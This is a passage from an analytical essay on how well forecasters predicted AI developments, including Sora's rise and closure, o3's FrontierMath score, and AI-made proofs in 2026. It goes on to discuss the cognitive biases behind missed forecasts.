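|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has released a second major version | 48% | 60% | Yes |
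| OpenAI has released a third major version | 10% | 11% | No |
| Sora can make videos of over ten minutes | 42% | 33% | No |
| Sora is the best text-to-video model | 61% | 71% | Probably no |

If the last statement counts as false, the November probabilities on Manifold's *OpenAI* page have an average Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than answering 50% every time. Traders were too optimistic about video length and Sora's lead over its rivals. When OpenAI released a product limited to 20-second videos, the probability for ten-minute videos fell only from 42% to 33%.

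On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released the second version of Sora inside a social app. Users scrolled through a feed of AI-made clips, much as they would on TikTok, and could put themselves and their friends into videos. The app topped the App Store and passed a million downloads in under five days.

The clearest early hint of this was on OpenAI's website. When Sora first came out in December 2024, OpenAI mentioned that it had feeds of recent and featured videos by other users. A careful reader might have guessed that a social network would follow, but nobody seems to have published a forecast that OpenAI would launch one, let alone that it would be a hit. The AI Digest survey for 2025 had no question on video.

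Opinions changed quickly after the launch. *User-Prompted Video*, from the technology newsletter Stratechery, collects two of the newsletter's verdicts, the first of which turned out to be the better forecast. At first, its writer wasn't sure "how compelling it will be in the long run". Once Sora had gone viral, the newsletter suggested that unlocking creativity was a big opportunity, and that this was bad news for Meta.

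OpenAI's early usage figures were also encouraging. The Sora team told Sequoia Capital that nearly everyone made a video on their first day, and that 70% of returning users made one when they came back. These are impressive numbers for a social app, where most people usually just watch. But they don't show how many people came back or for how long, which a forecaster would need to know to predict whether the app would last.

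### The decline and closure

Downloads fell by 32% in December 2025 and another 45% in January 2026, to about 37% of their November level. OpenAI announced on 24 March that it was closing Sora, and the app shut down on 26 April, less than seven months after its launch.

In October, a forecaster could have predicted Sora's decline. Social apps that become popular within days often lose users as the novelty wears off, so a sensible base rate for continued growth would have been low. The closure was harder to predict, because a rich company can keep a fading app running for years. In December, Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to license more than 200 of its characters for use in Sora for three years. Fifteen weeks later, OpenAI announced the closure, and Disney then abandoned the deal. Disney had presumably studied Sora more closely than any outside forecaster, and it still expected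 the product to last.

OpenAI gave no specific reason for closing Sora. Press reports cited high costs, a shortage of computing power and a shift towards business customers. Sora reportedly cost about a million dollars a day, and its users had fallen below 500,000. That is over $60 per user per month, more than three times the price of a standard ChatGPT subscription.

Of the three surprises, the closure arguably had the clearest warning sign, because Sora's cost problem had been public for two years. Murati had said in March 2024 that Sora was too expensive, and when OpenAI released it that December, it was "still working to make the technology affordable for everyone". But AI usually gets cheaper quickly, and in 2024 most forecasters would reasonably have expected the problem to shrink. Nobody seems to have asked a question such as "Will OpenAI still offer the Sora app in a year's time?",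 which would have made people weigh the known problem against the expected fall in costs.

Some traders sold their shares in the film market on the news. In the comments on Manifold, an automated trader called the closure a "major negative signal" and put the chance of a good AI-made film by early 2028 at about 12 to 15%, when the price was 28.5%. Another trader who had pushed the price down admitted to having been "a little hasty". A third pointed out that closing an expensive app didn't mean OpenAI had stopped its research on video. The closure was better evidence about the business of AI video than about the technology. There was also good reason to doubt the sell-off because the market is about whether any company's AI can make a film, and several rivals' models were already better than Sora.

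### Six questions inside one surprise

It is misleading to call Sora predictable or unpredictable as a whole, because a forecast can be right about some parts of an event and wrong about others. The log score makes it possible to add up the surprise part by part. If A, B and C are three parts of an event, then

surprise at all three = −log₂ P(A) − log₂ P(B given A) − log₂ P(C given A and B)

In January 2024, a forecaster might have given a 90% chance that a company would show a much better video generator within the year, a 30% chance that OpenAI would be first if that happened, and a 10% chance that the clips would last a minute if both happened. These numbers are invented, but not unreasonable for the time. Measured in bits, the surprise from the three parts is 0.15, 1.7 and 3.3, or 5.2 in total. Nearly two-thirds of it comes from the length of the clips and almost none from the existence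 of the product. Someone whose annual list predicts only that "video will be big this year" can claim a full hit for forecasting the easiest part.

The table covers the model and the app together. The last two questions are mostly about the app and have the fewest forecasts.

| Question | What people had forecast | What happened | Foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether | Video as the next wave of generative AI | Preview in February 2024, release in December | Yes |
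| When | OpenAI in March 2024: a release that year, possibly within a few months | Release on 9 December 2024 | The year, but not the month |
| How good | Rapid improvement on clips of 3 to 4 seconds; after the preview, a 93% chance of realistic animals | A minute in the preview, 20 seconds in the product, no animal clip that satisfied the judge | No: too low before the preview, too high after it |
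| By whom | OpenAI, Google, Meta or Runway | OpenAI | Partly |
| How widely used | A "nontrivial percentage" of online video; nothing about an app | First place in the App Store, a million downloads in under five days | No |
| For how long | Doubts about long-term appeal at launch, without a probability | App closed after less than seven months | No |

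## Which other AI releases and results caught forecasters out?

Like Sora's preview, most of the other famous surprises since 2022 were about what AI could do. In September and November 2026, AI solved two mathematical problems that forecasters had mostly expected to remain unsolved into the 2030s or beyond. In two earlier cases, the ability was old or expected, and the surprise was how many people used a product or who had made it.

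This sample was picked with hindsight and excludes releases that surprised nobody, so it can't be used to estimate how often surprises happen. Lists of surprises also tend to leave out disappointments, of which there have been many.

### ChatGPT

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of anything like the growth of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It had a million users within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The model behind it came from a series that OpenAI had finished training early in 2022, and developers could already pay to use similar models. The new part was a free web page where anybody could chat with the model.

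Many experts were surprised too. Respondents to the 2022 expert survey had thought AI was years away from several of these abilities, such as answering easily googled, open-ended factual questions better than an expert. Planned Obsolescence quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio telling a US Senate committee that he and "many others have been surprised by the giant leap". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had expected anything remotely like a human mind to take hundreds of years.

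Similar models were already on sale when the experts answered, so part of their error was probably in misjudging what existing models could do. They could have avoided some of it by spending an afternoon with the paid models, but would still have had little idea how many people would use a free version. Trying a model didn't always help, since some researchers who had used the free ChatGPT were surprised again by how well GPT-4 could program and reason.

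### Forecasts before and after o3

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and reported that it scored 24% on FrontierMath, a benchmark less than two months old on which the previous best score was 2%. The 24% figure deserves some suspicion because OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and, as Binksmith and colleagues note, had access to all the problems and solutions except a set of 50. But even the 18.7% that Epoch AI later measured was nine times the old record.

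The AI Digest survey was open at the time, so the FrontierMath forecasts made before and after the news form a natural experiment.

| | Before o3 | After o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked forecasters in the survey | 138 | 275 |
| Best reported score when they answered | 2% | 24% |
| Median forecast for the end of 2025 | about 11% | about 51% |
| Error (the outcome was 40.7%) | about 30 points too low | about 10 points too high |

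The two medians are calculated from the errors Epoch AI reports. Epoch AI describes the early median as "around 30%" below the outcome, which must mean percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues say o3's 24% passed that median. A median 30% lower in relative terms would be about 28%, too high for o3 to have passed.

The announcement cut the typical error by two-thirds, and forecasts became too high instead of too low. People who answered after it expected the score to rise about 27 points during 2025, but on Epoch AI's measurements it rose 22 points, from 18.7% to 40.7%. About half of their overshoot therefore came from OpenAI's high starting figure and half from expecting slightly too much growth.

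Answering late also helped people's overall rank. According to AI Futures Project, its staff member Thomas Larsen came 16th overall and 14th among those who answered after o3, so only two of the top 16 had answered before it. If timing made no difference, about five would have. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. One of the two was Ajeya Cotra, who registered her forecasts on 13 December and still came third. Daniel Kokotajlo came eighth among the 138 people who answered before o3, but 41st overall.

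People chose when to answer the survey, so those who answered in its first three weeks may have been keener or better informed than those who answered in January. The organisers also changed the starting scores partway through. Still, neither difference is likely to explain a gap of 40 points.

Smaller groups overreacted more. In February 2025, Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* had a median of 65.7% for FrontierMath, 25 points too high. Its median for RE-Bench, the machine-learning engineering test, was 1.25, against an outcome of 1.13. But its revenue median of $16.3 billion was almost the same as the AI Digest survey's. Only eight to fifteen people answered each question, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that o3 raised expectations of test scores but not of sales.

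Prediction markets had trouble dividing up the possible outcomes. The top bracket in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* ran from 30 to 100%. By January 2025 traders gave that bracket an 89% chance, so the market provided little information. Manifold opened a replacement with finer brackets, where in February traders gave a 38% chance to a score of 65% or more. By October they gave a 57% chance to a score below 35%. The actual score fell in the bracket from 40 to 45%, which had a 12% chance in February, so the result carried 3.1 bits of surprise.

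Some of that swing may have reflected uncertainty about measurement, since traders in the comments disagreed over whether Epoch AI's leaderboard or AI Digest's figure would settle the question. Epoch AI's reviewer was also caught out. In May 2025 he expected the score to clearly pass 50% by the end of the year and thought 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. He now thinks he gave too much weight to o3.

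### DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Mythos Preview

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, the day the AI Digest survey closed. R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1, and anyone could download it. Three months earlier, the State of AI Report had predicted an open model of this quality, so R1's ability was not very surprising. Few people had expected such a model to come from a small company owned by a Chinese hedge fund, or to cost so little. DeepSeek said the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million, excluding staff, research and earlier experiments.

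On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which took about $590 billion off the company's value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer of its chips. But DeepSeek had published the cost figure in its technical report a month before, so investors could have reacted sooner. By the summer Nvidia's shares had reached new highs, which suggests that investors had underestimated demand for chips in January.

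Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of how good it was at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) concludes that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear how much better the model was at finding new flaws in practice.

Somebody who had extended the trend a year earlier would have expected this level of skill in about November 2026. They would have been right about the end of 2026 but badly wrong about the middle of the year. Similarly, by May the model's time horizon on software tasks had nearly reached the length experts had forecast for the end of the year.

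### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Millennium Prize problem is whether their solutions always stay smooth or can "blow up", with a small part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution in which a vortex spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, as Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* explains. OpenAI's agents found it, and the company checked it with Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs.

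Several groups had made forecasts about AI and the Millennium problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, as well as superforecasters and the public, who gave similar answers. Manifold had two nearly identical markets, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* and *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*. A small group answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* lists prices from Kalshi, a real-money market.

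| Source | Date | Forecast | What had to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | AI solves a problem or substantially helps |
| Manifold, yes/no market | July 2025 | 31% before 2030 | AI produces an accepted proof |
| Manifold, market by year | July 2025 | 55% in 2025–2029 | The same |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | Median of December 2035 | AI works independently, and a journal publishes the proof after peer review |
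| Kalshi, via Solflare | June 2026 | 3% before 2027, 38% before 2030 | The Clay Mathematics Institute awards a prize |

The two Manifold prices are from the same day but differ by 24 points, so a single price from a market this small is a rough guide at best. In November 2025, the Metaculus median was June 2035, according to the list of similar questions on isinlor's *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020). It then moved six months further into the future during the year the solution arrived. A larger group of 61 forecasters expected the next Millennium problem to be solved, by humans or machines, in September 2031.

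The wording of the questions makes some of these forecasts look worse than they were. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds interviewed Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP. Mayland gave a 2% chance by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. His 2027 forecast was so low because LEAP's question required recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes and waits at least two years after a solution is published before recognising it.

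OpenAI's solution therefore can't qualify before September 2028. The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve no, and Mayland's 2% will get a Brier score of 0.0004, even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. If Todd's 7% answered the same question, the rule probably lowered it too, in which case 3.8 bits overstates his surprise.

But many forecasters seem to have ignored the rule. The experts' 10% for 2027 was too high for a question that needed a solution published by the end of 2025, and so was Kalshi's 13% for an award before 2028. The Metaculus question had no two-year wait, but its forecasters were still off by about nine years. That question may not resolve yes for this solution, because the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls it a milestone but attributes it to mathematicians and AI models working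 together. Kalshi's rules exclude counterexamples and disproofs, so traders could argue for years about whether a blow-up counts.

People with high forecasts were right about this question. According to LEAP's summary of the forecasters' reasons, they pointed out that computers can check mathematics, and thought that better versions of existing models, combined with tools such as Lean, would be enough. People with low forecasts thought the problems needed deep new concepts and perhaps a different kind of AI. One mathematician contrasted Olympiad problems, which gifted students solve in an afternoon with known techniques, with problems that can take up a whole career.

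Many of the low forecasts also relied on the base rate. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, or 0.04 a year. Two more were solved in 2026. At the earlier rate, the chance of two or more solutions in a single year was about 1 in 1,300.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the most accurate date. In January 2025 he said that his company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems, which press reports later identified as Navier–Stokes. That pointed to July 2026 at the latest, and OpenAI, rather than DeepMind, solved it two months after that. In June 2025 the president of the Clay institute said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Mayland called Hassabis's statement the biggest factor in his own forecast, while LEAP's low forecasters mostly ignored or dismissed it.

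### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Riemann hypothesis

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-made refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. Computer scientists had assumed the hypothesis in many proofs that other problems are hard. Other researchers posted simpler refutations within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). No forecasting panel or prediction market seems to have included a question about the hypothesis. Even a question such as "Will AI prove the hypothesis by 2030?" would have missed the result, because AI disproved it.

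On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is about how closely the prime numbers follow their expected average distribution. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code. On 21 November the bodies that run Lean said they had verified it, as Yates reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

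In October 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave an 86% chance of no proof. They gave 8% to a proof by humans and AI together, 3% to AI alone and 3% to humans alone, though only about twenty people had traded. If Alpöge's proof counts as a collaboration, its 8% chance amounts to 3.6 bits of surprise.

A larger Manifold market, with 85 forecasters, put the chance that AI would settle the hypothesis before 2035 at about 42% in June 2026, according to Coinrithm, a site that lists market prices. That left eight and a half years. If the chance was the same in every year, the chance for the second half of 2026 was

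1 − (1 − 0.42)^(0.5 / 8.5) ≈ 0.03

or 5 bits of surprise. Traders who expected AI to keep improving would have put less on 2026 and more on the 2030s, so the real surprise was probably larger.

As with Navier–Stokes, the official scores may not show that forecasters missed this result. The market from October 2025 requires peer review and publication in a prestigious journal. Alpöge put the written version at about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If no journal has published it by the deadline, "no proof" could still win. Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 5% in December 2025. It can resolve no because the proof came from Anthropic. If it does, traders who doubted that any AI could find a proof will collect along with those who doubted only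 OpenAI.

By November 2026, forecasters had already had several warnings of what AI could do in mathematics. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede list an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős that AI disproved in May, the Navier–Stokes solution, and the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October. They argue that a proof should give people understanding, which millions of lines of code do not. Their argument about what mathematics is for doesn't make the forecasts any better, because the markets were about whether the Riemann hypothesis would be proved.

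### Disappointments

Disappointments, such as a score that fails to rise, are easy to overlook because there is usually no announcement to date them by, as there was for OpenAI's o3.

SWE-bench Verified is the clearest quantified example. Lifland and Kokotajlo found progress on it surprisingly slow. By mid-2025 the best score had risen only about a fifth as much as *AI 2027* had forecast, and respondents to the AI Digest survey were also too optimistic. The 2025 FrontierMath result also disappointed anyone who had expected 65% after o3, although it would have amazed most people a year earlier.

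Language progressed faster than experts surveyed in 2016 had expected, but game-playing and robotics progressed more slowly. A list of surprises that started with ChatGPT would leave out the slower progress.

Some products came late, including Apple's rebuilt Siri and Sora itself. DeepMind's work on Navier–Stokes is another example. A press report in June 2025 called a solution "imminent", but in December traders on Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* gave it only a 22% chance, and by March 2026 that had fallen to 13%. Traders were right to discount the report as a forecast about DeepMind, though it was a better forecast about AI than almost anything else available.

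### Which kind of surprise is commonest?

The cases fall into four kinds, depending on what forecasters got most wrong. In a capability surprise, AI did a task better or worse than people expected by that date. In a timing surprise, a product that a company had already announced came out earlier or later than expected. In the third kind, forecasters misjudged who would make an AI system, and in the fourth, how many people would use it.

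| Case | Forecast beforehand | What happened | Main surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | None for users | A million users in five days | Adoption |
| o3, December 2024 | About 11% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 24% reported a year early | Capability |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | An open model would beat o1 within a year | A small Chinese company made it cheaply | Maker |
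| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Capability (worse) |
| Siri, 2025 | Apple would speed up personal AI on devices | Delay to 2026 | Timing |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | On trend, this hacking skill in about November 2026 | Seven months early | Capability |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Median of 2035 for AI working alone | Solved | Capability |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, October 2026 | None | Refuted | Capability |
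| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | About 3% for the second half of 2026 | Proved | Capability |

Capability surprises are the most common kind, with six of the nine cases. But three of those six are mathematical results that came within eleven weeks, from two companies whose models were improving at the same time. If those three count as one surprise, capability accounts for four of seven cases.

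Errors about capability are also hard to separate from errors about timing. Most forecasters expected AI to reach 24% on FrontierMath or solve a Millennium problem eventually, so those misses could equally be called errors of timing. The distinction hardly matters for a year-ahead forecast, because a confident "no" is wrong whether the ability arrives nine years early or nobody expected it at all.

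The count probably favours capability for another reason. Test scores and theorems have exact dates and clear results, so people write questions about them and notice when the forecasts are wrong. Adoption seldom has either. The revenue miss was one of the largest in the AI Digest survey, but it built up over twelve months of sales, and no single release drew attention to it.

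## Why do surprises keep escaping year-ahead forecasts?

At least six things could make forecasters miss big AI events, and most misses probably have more than one cause. There may also be little to explain, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster sees some unlikely events happen.

### Results that companies haven't published

AI companies usually know about a new result for weeks or months before they publish it, while everybody else forecasts from older ones. In July 2022, Hypermind's forecasters expected the best MMLU score a year later to be 72.5%. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, which scored 86.4%, the next month but didn't release it until March 2023.

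The AI Digest survey suggests how much unpublished results can improve a forecast. OpenAI announced o3 while Binksmith and colleagues were still collecting answers, and the typical error on FrontierMath then fell from about 30 points to about 10. Anyone at OpenAI who had seen o3's score in early December could already have made the more accurate forecast.

Secrecy doesn't by itself make forecasts too low. Suppose every company published its results six months late. Outsiders would start from results that were six months old, but the results used to score their forecasts would also be six months old, so they would still have to predict only twelve months of progress. If companies then cut the delay to two months, the public would see sixteen months of progress in a single year, and forecasts that assumed twelve would be too low. Secrecy is therefore a good reason for outsiders to be unsure,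 but a weaker explanation for why they have so often guessed too low.

Forecasters also overlook results that are public. Carlini asked how well the best AI system would do in a programming contest by 2027. Even the highest guess from some respondents was that it would beat less than half of the human contestants. Carlini thinks this was probably wrong on the day they wrote it, because OpenAI's o1 could already have done better in some contests. Respondents were also far too pessimistic about the price of using a model, although DeepSeek's V3 already cost only about a dollar per million tokens (word fragments). In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI noticed that some of the lower forecasts for SWE-bench Verified started from 55%, probably because the organisers didn't add o3's score of 71.7% until several weeks after the survey opened.

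Secrecy doesn't seem to be the main problem, because people inside the companies have a mixed forecasting record. Demis Hassabis forecast well on the Navier–Stokes problem, but he made his prediction in public and many forecasters dismissed it. Other company leaders have tended to set deadlines that were too early. They also have products to sell, so their public statements may not match their private forecasts.

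### Smooth progress and sudden effects

A product can improve steadily for years and still seem to appear suddenly, if people only want it once it is good enough. Suppose an AI agent must complete a fifty-step job, and a mistake at any step ruins the job. If the error rate at each step is e, the agent succeeds with probability (1 − e)⁵⁰.

| Error rate per step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
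| 8% | 2% |
| 4% | 13% |
| 2% | 36% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 78% |

If an agent's error rate halves every year, customers who want it to succeed more than half the time may ignore the first three versions and buy the fourth. Sales would then jump suddenly, even though the error rate had kept falling at the same pace.

ChatGPT fits this account. Similar models were already on sale, so the threshold it crossed had more to do with price and ease of use than with ability.

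Some jumps in test scores also look smoother when the scores are converted to odds (the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved). The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% before o3 to 40.7% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026, which gives odds of 0.02, 0.69 and 15.7. The odds grew about 34-fold in the first year and 23-fold in the next nine months. Someone who expected the odds to keep growing at the first year's pace would have predicted about 91% for September 2026, while someone who expected the score to keep rising by the same number of points a year would have predicted about 70%.

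The odds calculation uses a benchmark chosen after the results were known, and the same method would have given too high a forecast for SWE-bench Verified. The odds there grew less in 2025 than they did on FrontierMath, rising only 1.7-fold if the starting score is o3's 71.7%, or 3.5-fold if it is the older 55%.

A more basic weakness of the threshold account is that nobody knows in advance where the threshold is. It is easy to say after a product succeeds that it had become good enough. To predict the Sora app's success this way, a forecaster would have needed to know how realistic and how easy to make clips had to be before millions of people wanted to make them. Most of those people then lost interest, although the clips hadn't got worse.

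### Questions nobody asked

A survey covers only what its organisers thought to ask about. People given a list of possibilities also tend to underestimate the chance of something not on it, even when the list includes an "other" option.

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; first published in 1978) is the classic evidence. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into categories. The researchers asked students to imagine 100 occasions when a car wouldn't start and estimate how many were due to each cause. One group saw six named causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the named causes plus "all other problems", and the researchers warned them that the named causes probably didn't cover everything.

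*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which people used a diagram of possible causes to estimate why a car would fail to start. People who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group's diagram left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief, which should have raised that category to 46.8%. Their figure was only about double the first group's, a fifth of the increase needed, and they gave the rest to the causes still shown. In another experiment, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start at all.

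The researchers then tried professional mechanics, who averaged about fifteen years of experience. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing causes as the students. *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, a chapter from a handbook for intelligence analysts, gives a more favorable account, in which the mechanics raised their estimate for "other problems" half as much as they should have and people who weren't mechanics did much worse. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust enough. Expertise in AI therefore probably helps forecasters remember what a questionnaire leaves out, without solving the problem.

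Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In this theory, people give probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. When A and B are the only possibilities,

judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Breaking a general description into a list of specific ones, which psychologists call unpacking, usually raises its total support. The list reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten and makes the ones they had remembered more vivid. Suppose someone is asked about OpenAI's biggest new product next year, and "a better chatbot" has a support of 60 while "something else" has 20. They would judge the probability of "something else" to be 20/80, or 25%. If "something else" is unpacked into "a social app, a web browser, a device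 or something else", its support might rise to 40 and its judged probability to 40/100, or 40%, though the facts are the same.

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58%. Other people judged cancer, heart attack and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

Doctors make the same mistake. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above", and their average for "none of the above" was 50%. The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". The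 average for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

The doctors may reasonably have taken a diagnosis on the list as a hint that it was likely, but Redelmeier and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result. They asked four groups of doctors to each judge the probability of a different outcome for a heart attack patient, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The doctors knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, yet the average answers added up to 164%. When the researchers gave medical students only two possibilities, the average answers were 78% for surviving the hospital stay and 21% for dying during it, a total of 99%. If people exaggerated the probability of whatever they were asked about, this total would also have been well above 100%.

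These experiments are good evidence about how people use lists, but nobody seems to have repeated them with AI forecasters. Unasked questions also can't explain every miss, because forecasts were wrong on some questions that somebody did ask, such as those about MATH scores, company revenue and the Millennium problems. At least six of the previous section's nine cases had a relevant published forecast. Misses are easier to find when a forecast was published, though, so the nine cases probably understate how often nobody asked.

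### Ranges that are too narrow

*You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) invited readers to make forecasts because many people had very confident opinions about AI and would have been equally confident five years earlier. The answers showed this confidence, with some respondents 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between 300 and 500 billion dollars. OpenAI reached the top of that range in October 2025, about a year after the survey began and more than a year before 2027.

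On the programming question, so many of the respondents' ranges don't overlap that at most half could contain the answer. If half of a group give ranges entirely below 50% and the other half give ranges entirely above it, no result can fall inside more than half of the ranges. Nine in ten should contain the answer, so at least 40% of the group must then be overconfident in a simple sense.

People open to the idea that training a model might cost tens of billions of dollars also tended to give much wider ranges than people who were sure it would stay below one billion. Developers have since spent more than a billion on a single model, so the more confident group was wrong.

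People give ranges that are too narrow on most subjects, not only AI. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give ranges they are 98% sure of, the true value falls outside them 20 to 50% of the time instead of 2%. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from a best guess and don't move far enough away from it. Experts also give ranges that are too narrow. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it.

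The best evidence against this explanation is the AI Digest survey, where 77% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome. This suggests that keen forecasters can give ranges of about the right width for a year ahead, at least on average. Carlini's respondents answered thirty questions, each for both 2027 and 2030, and may have spent only about a minute on each, so they may not have thought very hard about the extremes. But even the AI Digest respondents did badly on revenue, so their average result would have been little help to a reader who cared most about that question.

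### Many small chances

A forecaster can be right to call each of twenty events unlikely and still be wrong to expect a year without surprises. If the events are independent and each has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

With fifty such events, the chance that at least one happens is 92%, so a forecaster could be confident of a surprise without knowing which one to expect.

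But AI events are not independent. Suppose one year in five is fast and the rest are slow, and each event has a 21% chance in a fast year and a 1% chance in a slow one. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one surprise falls to 34%, and the chance of three or more rises from 8% to 17%.

| How the twenty events are related | At least one happens | Three or more happen |
|---|---|---|
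| Only one can happen | 100% | 0% |
| Independent | 64% | 8% |
| Fast and slow years | 34% | 17% |
| All happen or none do | 5% | 5% |

In every row, the expected number of surprises is one. Correlation bunches surprises into fewer years without changing how many there are in the long run. A weak correlation is enough to do this; in the third row, it is only about 0.13 between any two events. The three big mathematical results of autumn 2026 look like that kind of bunching.

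People are bad at this arithmetic. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone, which is impossible. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* calls this error one of the most reliable findings in research on judgment. The errors are consistent with people averaging the two chances instead of combining them. Someone who averages twenty chances of 5% gets 5%, and so expects a year without surprises.

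But the arithmetic doesn't show that anyone's forecasts are wrong, since it would apply equally to football or the weather. The number of events is also arbitrary, because a list of twenty possible surprises could be split into forty or merged into ten.

### Expecting things to stay the same

Forecasters who expect little change are usually right. In Carlini's survey, the typical forecast for American unemployment was close to its level at the time, and Carlini calls "things will stay the same" a generally good guess. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had learned this from questions about wars and elections. They then gave the four headline AI results that happened an average chance of 9.7%.

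A base rate averaged over past years gives too low a forecast when the rate is rising, though it works well when the rate is steady. Suppose the expected number of major AI results in a field doubles every year and reaches one this year. Over the five years ending this year, that adds up to about 1.9 results, or 0.39 a year. If the doubling continues, the field should produce two next year, about five times the five-year average.

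People make the same mistake about natural disasters. Slovic and colleagues quote research on people living on flood plains, who treated recent floods as the worst they needed to worry about and found it hard to imagine a flood that had never happened.

On biological risks, superforecasters and subject experts both seem to have drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with biological tasks, according to a 2025 study mentioned by Epoch AI. The biologists presumably knew the subject well, so a habit learned from geopolitics can't fully explain the error.

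Dropping the habit would also have made forecasts less accurate, since individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat the rule of predicting no change. On AI, that rule worked well for public concern in 2025 and very badly for revenue. Forecasters need a way to tell which quantities are changing, and those known for accurate election forecasts may not have one.

### Could it be mostly hindsight?

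Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was. Baruch Fischhoff, one of the fault-tree researchers, ran an early experiment on it in the 1970s. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, people estimated the chances of various outcomes. When they later tried to remember their estimates, they tended to recall higher chances than they had actually given for the outcomes they believed had happened.

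People who review intelligence analysts' work tend to see events as more foreseeable than they were, according to the blog Datadoodle's summary of Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a handbook written for the CIA. The same bias probably makes AI forecasters look more careless than they were. A paper from 2022 now seems to point straight to Sora, but hundreds of other promising papers from that year led nowhere.

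But hindsight can't change a probability that somebody wrote down beforehand, such as the 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave AI of winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. If anything, hindsight bias hides misses, because people who never recorded a forecast may believe that they saw the event coming.

Selective memory is a bigger problem for anyone counting surprises. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers, which ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Readers' estimates of how often people died from each cause closely followed the coverage. Surprising AI releases similarly get far more attention than the many forecasts that turned out about right, so a reader could easily overestimate how often forecasters fail.

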